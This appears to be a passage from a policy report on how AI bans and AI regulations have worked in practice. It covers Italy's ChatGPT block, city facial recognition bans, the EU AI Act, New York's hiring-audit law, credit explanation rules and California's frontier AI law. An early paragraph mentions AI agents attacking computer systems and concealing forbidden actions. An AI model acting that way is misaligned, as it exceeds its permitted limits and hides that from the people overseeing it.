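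The selection also underrepresents hidden faults in particular, because investigators can't record a cause they haven't found. Suppose 100 systems cause harm, and the cause is hidden in half of them. If investigators identify 90% of the visible causes and 10% of the hidden ones, they will record 45 visible causes and five hidden ones. Hidden faults will then make up 10% of the recorded cases but 50% of all cases. Better interpretability tools would make such faults easier to find, so their recorded share could rise even if the systems did not change.

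The mix of causes may also be changing. Robodebt was a formula, and the Dutch systems scored people on indicators that officials had chosen. Some AI agents have already attacked computer systems or concealed forbidden actions, and this behavior is more likely to have causes that the agents' makers did not choose and cannot easily see. To estimate how common such causes are, investigators would need to examine a random sample of deployed systems, including many that no one has complained about.

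## What happened when AI was banned

Most AI systems that governments have banned so far have legitimate uses, unlike nudifying apps, so people lost something useful. Economists have measured those losses in detail only for Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT. The other bans led to exceptions, workarounds and repeals, which are better evidence of whether people obeyed the bans and whether the bans lasted than of how much harm they prevented.

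### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI paused ChatGPT after discovering a fault that let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March and restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data in training. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that the block came without warning. The block is useful to researchers because neither programmers nor investors had time to prepare.

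Studies of the block compare the change in Italy with the change in countries that kept ChatGPT. If Italian programmers' output fell from 100 to 97 while French programmers' output rose from 100 to 102, the estimated effect would be −5 points. The method assumes that output in both countries would have changed by the same amount without the block.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They found that Italians' output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. They later replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users for four working days on each side of the block and found no significant overall change in output. The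 results are consistent with anything from a 4% fall to a 9% rise in the share of days on which people produced something. But Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a reported bug or finishing a small task.

Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub since 2017, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving them code with faults they could not recognise. It may also simply have distracted them.

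Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. Without ChatGPT, output fell by 6.4%, with the largest drop among the least experienced programmers. Use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%.

The longer study is a better guide to the effects of a lasting ban, because software projects often take more than four days. But a longer period also gives other differences between countries more time to affect the result. For example, Italy has a public holiday on 25 April, but France does not.

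Italians could also bypass the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for VPNs, which make users appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, which hides users' location. Bonabi and colleagues think such workarounds had little effect on their results. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. These studies therefore measure the effect of losing one product, and a ban on all language models would probably hurt programmers more.

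Investors seem to have expected larger losses. Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe, accounting for how much of each company's work ChatGPT could do or assist. During the block, the more exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their value relative to the less exposed ones, although the Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly. The exposed companies' shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Investors may have feared further restrictions, as Bertomeu and colleagues suggest, but something unrelated to the block may also have pushed the shares down.

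The evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because it compares people assessing the same company. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block than foreign analysts covering the same Italian firms. It also found that forecasts became less accurate.

None of these studies measured how much the block protected privacy, which was its purpose. Italy did get OpenAI to change its service within a month. The block worked more like a way to enforce conditions than a permanent ban, and the authority lifted it once OpenAI had met them.

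### City bans on police facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own police from using facial recognition. Boston, Minneapolis and several others followed. San Francisco's ban covers city departments but not private businesses or the federally controlled parts of its airport. Portland, Oregon, went further and barred private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

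San Francisco had to amend even this apparently simple ban after seven months. The law defined facial recognition so broadly that it outlawed city employees' iPhones, which unlock by recognising the owner's face.

Police also found workarounds. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run searches for them at least five times since the ban and had gotten no matches. Officers in Austin, Texas, had done so at least 13 times and had gotten some matches. Closing this gap requires a rule against using other agencies' results, as well as records that let outsiders check whether officers follow that rule.

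Some governments soon loosened their bans. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia largely barred local police from using it in 2021, then replaced the ban a year later with conditions that included a minimum accuracy of 98%. New Orleans police did not follow the looser rules. The city allowed only searches for particular suspects, but The Washington Post reported in 2025 that officers had spent about two years receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras.

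It is hard to say how these bans affected crime. Murders rose by almost 30% across the United States in 2020, the year Boston and Portland passed their bans, so a rise in either city would be weak evidence that its ban increased crime. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) studied 268 sampled cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that adopting the technology was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. If the technology caused this, a ban could lead to more deaths. But police forces that buy facial recognition may also introduce other new methods at about the same time, and those might explain the lower rates.

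How much the technology helps probably depends on how police use it. Politico examined almost a year of requests made after New Orleans lifted its ban and found that most searches failed to identify a suspect. Nearly all the people police were searching for were Black.

There is also little evidence on wrongful arrests. By January 2025, The Washington Post had identified at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. If 5% of Americans lived under a ban and bans had no effect, there would still be a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that none of eight such arrests happened in those places. A comparison between cities would need many more known cases to show that bans prevent wrongful arrests, although police who never run a search cannot act on a false match.

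### The European Union's prohibited practices

The EU AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Andrews lists most of them in plain language in *First EU AI Act provisions now in effect*. Nearly all have limits or exceptions written into the law.

| Banned practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty | Applies only if significant harm results or is likely |
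| Scoring people on their social behaviour | Applies only if the resulting treatment is disproportionate or unrelated to the original context |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face databases from online images or security footage | Applies only to untargeted collection |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
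| Inferring traits such as race or religion from a person's body or face | Some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data remains legal |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Police may search for missing people, certain serious suspects or imminent threats, usually with prior authorisation |

Because of these exceptions, authorities often need to understand a system before they can tell whether the ban covers it. An inspector can see that police are using live facial recognition without knowing how it works. But deciding whether a crime prediction is based solely on someone's profile requires knowing what information the system uses, so better transparency would make the ban on such predictions easier to enforce.

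For the first 18 months, authorities had little power to enforce the bans. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first official review of the list of banned practices, dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* dates it to 2 August 2025, the deadline for member states to name their authorities. Many states missed that deadline. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

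Member states told the European Commission that they had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans were effective. The Commission also looked for new dangers in a database of 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, a period that covers 13 months before the bans and four months after. The database contains mostly short summaries of news stories from around the world, so it could hardly show whether the bans had reduced harm in Europe.

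Some campaigners wanted the EU to extend the ban on emotion recognition to migration, where the technology is legal but subject to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission replied that it lacked evidence that those rules would be insufficient. The rules had not yet begun to apply, so nobody could have collected any.

The AI Act's bans will be difficult to enforce against companies outside the EU. Clearview AI, an American company, built a huge database of faces from pictures on the internet. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had already fined it a total of more than €90 million under data protection law before the bans applied. The company has no office in the EU and argued that EU law did not cover it.

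### The ban on nudifying tools

In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a further ban by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press release, 2026). The ban, which took effect on 2 December, covers AI systems that create or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

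The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell a system designed for nudification, or any system that lacks reasonable measures to prevent it. The rule on purpose-built tools is a true ban, and an inspector can usually apply it by reading the app's own advertising. The rule on safeguards is closer to regulation, because a general image generator remains legal if its maker takes adequate precautions. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such precautions. To apply this rule, an inspector has to test how easily users can defeat the safeguards.

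The EU's AI Office enforces the ban against systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems within very large online platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. This should include Grok on X. National authorities handle most other systems, which probably include most nudifying websites. In June, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the practical arrangements were not yet fully defined (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*).

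Researchers could eventually test the ban by comparing how often people in the EU and elsewhere visited nudifying sites before and after 2 December. VPN use would make this comparison less reliable, and the comparison would miss images people make on their own computers. A fall in visits would still be good evidence that the ban had made casual abuse harder.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

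On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to leading models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

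The withdrawal shows that a government can remove a leading model quickly. Customers use such models through the company's own computers, so the government only has to compel one company. It could not remove an image model this way once thousands of people had downloaded it.

Researchers do not appear to have measured what customers lost or what risk the withdrawal prevented. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders cannot properly judge whether the government stopped a real danger or what another company would need to do to avoid the same treatment.

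### Why some older bans held

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted and later banned CFCs, chemicals that were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Few companies made them, and manufacturers could switch to substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

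The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no comparable means of detection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also grow dangerous germs, so foreign governments struggled to tell vaccine laboratories from weapons laboratories.

A ban on training very powerful AI would resemble the ban on CFCs in one respect, because few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. But AI has no obvious substitute with the same commercial and military value. Research on better algorithms is more like biological research, since a small group can do it in an ordinary building, so technical checks of known data centres might not reveal it.

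### Proposals without a record

Nobody has yet tried to ban superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Good evidence of safety from transparency research could therefore help end such a ban sooner, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centres, which would restrict harmless AI along with dangerous systems.

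In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The question did not cover what respondents would give up for more caution, such as earlier medical treatments or a lead over China.

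Rules on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action, are closer to agreement. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write them. Governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

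The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that governments ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and regulate many of the others. Under such a rule, better interpretability could move a weapon out of the banned category. The committee also proposed banning autonomous weapons designed to target people, based on an ethical objection that better interpretability would not resolve.

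### A clear line and a reversible delay

A city council can ban its police from using facial recognition even if council members don't know how a neural network compares faces. A ban can therefore protect people before transparency research succeeds.

Supporters also argue that a government can end an unnecessary delay but cannot undo a catastrophe. The record of AI bans partly supports this. Italy lifted its block after four weeks, and New Orleans and Virginia abandoned their bans within two years. But *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that a temporary halt could become permanent in practice, as bans on human genetic engineering might. These short-lived bans caused visible problems for police or businesses, whereas a ban on superintelligence would mostly prevent benefits that nobody had yet experienced, so there might be less pressure to lift it.

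If advanced AI would save lives, even a temporary delay would let some people die who could have been saved. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, weighs the harm of delay against the reduction in AI risk. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Suppose safe superintelligence would eliminate both. To be worthwhile, another year of delay would then have to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give future generations.

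On this reasoning, a year of safety research that reduces the risk from 20% to 18% easily justifies the delay, but a later year that reduces it from 5% to 4.95% does not. Carlsmith therefore expects a few years of delay to be worthwhile but objects to demanding a formal proof of safety before development resumes. The calculation depends on safety research making progress, so it does not support a ban that also stops most of that research.

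Others worry that delaying a ban could make it impossible. *The Closing Window* (2026) analyses how changes in AI development could prevent governments from restraining it later.

### Definitions, rivals and secret research

A ban on superintelligence would need a definition that inspectors could apply before anyone had built it. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a law would probably have to use a substitute such as computing power. A low limit would stop useful and harmless research, while a high one might let a dangerous model through, especially as algorithms improve. San Francisco could correct its mistake about iPhones in a few months, but a government might not be able to correct a mistake about superintelligence.

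Critics also argue that a ban would only hand the lead to rivals who ignored it. Carlsmith replies that each country's best choice may depend on what the other does. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does and 10% if both go slowly. You have a reason to race if your rival is racing. But if your rival is going slowly, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you might well prefer to go slowly too.

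Competing companies can face the same choice in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Carlsmith's argument does not work for a government that thinks the risk is small, because such a government would gain from racing no matter what others did.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether an agreement is so difficult to reach. Several heads of leading AI companies say that AI could be extremely dangerous, and they have the wealth and connections to negotiate with each other and approach China's leader. Grace's earlier essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people tend to dismiss attempts to slow AI without much thought. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a race as inevitable, and several American companies have since supported pacing. But those willing to agree would still need a way to check whether others keep their promises.

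Carlsmith thinks secret algorithmic research is one of the greatest difficulties for a ban. By one estimate, the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. A secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power could therefore match a leader who had stopped after about 27 months (8 × log₂(10)). With 1%, it would need about 53 months. Progress might be slower if a ban reduced the number of researchers and experiments, or faster if AI did the research.

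Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably prevent dangerous AI development for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but that a ban lasting decades would be much harder to maintain.

### Who would control the exceptions

A ban can also concentrate power. But within one country, a regulator can approve or stop AI systems without building any itself, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about domestic rules.

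An international body would have more trouble deciding when a country could resume development, because its inspectors might need to see that country's most valuable algorithms, and each government would fear that the inspectors would pass these secrets to a rival. Bringing all advanced AI into a single shared project could avoid this, but whoever controlled the project could become extremely powerful. Detecting secret work on algorithms would also require alarming levels of surveillance of researchers. If democracies obeyed a ban while authoritarian countries evaded it, the authoritarian countries could gain a lasting advantage. Carlsmith regards these as serious reasons to reject some bans, but still thinks governments should develop the ability to stop dangerous AI.

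Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, prefer resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, withstand and recover from harm. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, leaving time for institutions to adapt. In their view, restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those companies. They would put more effort into defences such as fixing vulnerable software and screening orders for dangerous DNA. These defences are useful no matter who built the AI used in an attack.

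This is a good argument against relying on bans to stop every misuse of general-purpose AI. Governments can adopt most of these defences whether or not they ban anything, and a ban that delays dangerous capabilities would give them more time to do so. Resilience can help a hospital restore its files after a cyberattack, but it is weaker protection against harms that happen quickly or are irreversible, such as classmates sharing a fake nude image that nobody can fully recall.

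## How rules for deployed systems have worked

Since July 2023, New York City has let employers use hiring software only under certain conditions, and US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Such rules test steps 3 and 4 of the substitution argument, because lawmakers wrote them to get information about a system to people who can use that information and to give companies a reason to respond.

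### New York's audits of hiring software

Many employers use software to score or filter job applications before a person reads them. Local Law 144 allows employers in New York City to use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the auditor must be independent and that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

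The auditor does not need to understand how the tool works. For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the main figure is the impact ratio, a group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. If a tool passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.42/0.60, or 0.7. US agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

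Local Law 144 makes employers publish their ratios but sets no minimum. Its supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with bad results, and employers to choose fairer tools for fear of lawsuits under other laws.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Five months after the law took effect, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reported how many employers had published audits or notices to candidates. For the study, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students and a follow-up survey found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

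These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and only one of them has to publish an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight a company gives the score. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice:

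- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It notifies candidates by email or post.
- It has put the documents somewhere hard to find.

Only some of these are violations. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law worked like a local ban for that company.

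Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A low impact ratio could help rejected applicants win a lawsuit much more expensive than the fine for one violation, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the city caught one violator in a hundred and always charged the maximum, the expected fine would be only $5,475 a year. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Lambin and Raizonville's model predicts this kind of concealment.

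### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies manage job applications with software that often includes automated screening.

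In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. In the earlier and smaller collection by Wright and colleagues, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. The two results are compatible because each audit reports many ratios. If an audit has 30 ratios and each has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one will be is about 50%.

Many of the audits are poor evidence of whether the tools are biased. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and some audits gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. Those scores don't show how the tool treats real people. Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The results may not apply to that employer, because employers choose their own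 pass marks, and a tool that passes two groups equally often at one mark may not do so at another.

Missing data are a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has A known applicants, of whom S passed, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true pass rate lies between

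S/(A + x) and (S + x)/(A + x).

The lower limit assumes that all the applicants whose group was not recorded belonged to the group in question and failed, and the upper limit assumes that they all belonged to it and passed. Suppose 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men passed, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If the men's pass rate stays at 50%, the women's could be anywhere from 33% to 50%, and their impact ratio from 0.67 to 1.

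On these extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unrecorded applicants instead belonged to each group in the same proportions as the recorded ones, the figure falls to 28%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty, yet employers and software companies sometimes present the document as proof of fairness.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers send audits to a public register in a standard format and keep old audits available. In New York, some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

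### An agency waiting for complaints

New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. DLA Piper reports that when the comptroller's staff called the city's general helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Many violations would have been missed even if every call had got through, because applicants cannot complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using.

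The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the department had access to technical help from another city office but did not use it consistently.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

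Enforcement may be getting stronger. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies that a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division have made the department more aggressive, with algorithmic decisions among its priorities. Better enforcement would probably produce more audits, but it would not force an employer to stop using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5, because Local Law 144 does not require this.

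Other states have chosen different combinations of rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or other protected characteristics. It also requires employers to tell workers about the AI, but has postponed the detailed rules on how to do so. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027 but no audits. Employers there still have a reason to test for bias, because courts may consider such testing when judging a discrimination claim. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that Connecticut dropped an earlier proposal to make employers state the main reasons for an adverse decision.

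### Reasons for a refused loan

US credit law already imposes the duty that Connecticut dropped. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal, so that they can correct mistakes and detect discrimination. The law is older than modern AI and makes no exception for lenders that cannot explain their models.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not use a complex algorithm to refuse credit if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lawyers' summary on JD Supra advised lenders that they had to understand their models, including those built by other companies, well enough to give such reasons. The CFPB clarified in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that ticking a generic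 reason on its sample form was not enough.

These circulars created demand for a reliable way to measure which facts had counted most against each applicant. Banks needed one to keep using neural networks, because they could not read the reasons off directly as they could with a scorecard.

The CFPB withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* describes the withdrawal of several pieces of guidance on credit refusals by AI. The duty remains because it comes from the Act, and the circulars only explained how the regulator interpreted it. But a lender that gives vague reasons now faces less risk of action by the regulator, and rejected applicants may have to challenge those reasons in court.

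A larger change followed in 2026. Until then, a lender could break the law through disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group without a good enough business reason, even if nobody intended the harm. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that a new rule, in force since 21 July, removes disparate impact from the regulation. None of the three main changes the article lists affects the duty to give reasons. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The agency had already stopped looking for disparate impact and was concentrating on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant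 Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

US credit law therefore still requires a form of transparency, but it has lost a rule about results. The bank whose network gives lower scores to people who shop at certain stores must still tell a rejected credit card applicant that their shopping was a factor. But if nobody at the bank intended to discriminate, the federal credit regulator will no longer object to the effect on one ethnic group. As in Blattner and colleagues' model, an explanation alone gives the bank no reason to change its algorithm.

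Other laws still give lenders a reason to avoid disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that it remains illegal under the Fair Housing Act, which covers most home loans, and under some state laws. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model had used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested for this. Courts may also reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Comparing lending in different states before and after July 2026 could eventually show how much effect the rule on disparate impact had.

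### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone, and gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice have made this right much more useful.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a low score. The applicant asked how the score had been calculated, and SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. If the court had agreed, the applicant could have learned very little, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores. The court ruled in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the company that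 has the information must provide it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

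The bank in the earlier example could do this without understanding its network. It could rerun the application with lower debts, see whether the score passed the limit, and tell the applicant that €3,000 less debt would have been enough. However, any of several changes might have led to approval, including different shopping habits, and the bank would have reason to mention the least embarrassing one. An inspector who could also run the model could check for this.

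Companies can still claim that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, but they must then show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. This is a practical way to deal with the kind of secrecy that protected SyRI and COMPAS.

SCHUFA later announced a simpler score based on 12 criteria, which people can calculate for themselves. The ruling was probably not the only cause, since the agency had faced public criticism for years. Still, the agency was under legal pressure to explain its scores, and it chose a model that people can understand, as Rudin recommends. Researchers do not appear to have counted how many people have used the rulings to correct an error or overturn a refusal.

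### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU AI Act requires more than explanations of individual decisions. Its main rules cover high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, CV-sorting software, exam scoring and the safety parts of surgical robots, according to the European Commission's overview. Developers must meet requirements before selling such a system, and in most cases they check their own compliance. The table applies the main requirements to the bank's credit model.

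| Requirement | What the developer has to do | What somebody has to measure or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to applicants' rights | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data quality | Use representative training data and look for bias | Which groups to compare, and how |
| Records | Document the system and log its operation | Which events an inspector will need |
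| Transparency | Give the bank instructions for interpreting scores | Whether loan officers interpret them correctly |
| Human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits and overrule it | How many errors the overseers catch |
| Accuracy and robustness | Reach an "appropriate" level of both | Which measure to use, and what level is enough |

Banks also have to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. Violating these duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

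Most of the entries in the last column have no agreed answer. The EU planned to provide answers for many of them through harmonised standards, which are technical documents that specify how to meet a legal requirement. Developers do not have to follow the standards, but authorities presume that those who do have met the requirement. Without standards, each developer has to guess what an inspector will accept.

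The European Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for these documents in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. Rules for uses such as lending and hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and rules for AI inside products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. By October 2026 the organisations had published one standard, according to the European Parliament's research service. It covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. The others were still in development.

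Applicants have waited longer for protection because people had not agreed on how to measure compliance. This is some evidence for doing more research before making rules. But the AI Act also led to much of the work on standards, because the Commission requested that work to make the Act usable. If legislators had waited for the standards before passing a law, they might have waited much longer.

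### Which requirements experts can check

*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines two checklists for governments that buy AI systems, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum, to see which requirements a qualified expert could verify. It starts from the premise that a requirement nobody can check gives little protection.

Some checks are fairly easy. Experts can measure how often labellers agree about the training data, test a system on data from outside sources, or set an alarm for when a chosen figure passes a limit. A bank could set such an alarm today on its approval rates for different groups.

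Other checks need new methods. In an example from Shen and colleagues, inspectors can measure how often people disagreed when labelling traffic images for a self-driving car, but nobody knows how much disagreement would make the car unsafe. Tracking many figures at once is also difficult. If an inspector monitors 100 figures and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A higher threshold for raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but miss more real problems.

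Better methods will not settle every requirement. Experts can measure several kinds of fairness, but lawmakers or courts still have to choose which kind lenders must provide. Likewise, when a technical committee at a standards organisation picks an acceptable error rate, it is also deciding how much harm people should tolerate.

### Rules for frontier models

Measurement is hardest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and American lawmakers have mostly avoided setting limits for them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model when they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are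 in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

This design deals with step 3 by sending incident reports to an official body. It deals less fully with step 4, because a company can be fined for breaking its own plan, but the law does not say how safe the plan must make the company's models. A company that commits to strict precautions therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

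California does not appear to have announced any penalty under the law. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published plan required. OpenAI denied this and said the plan required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Regulators may struggle to prove a violation when the company wrote the rule.

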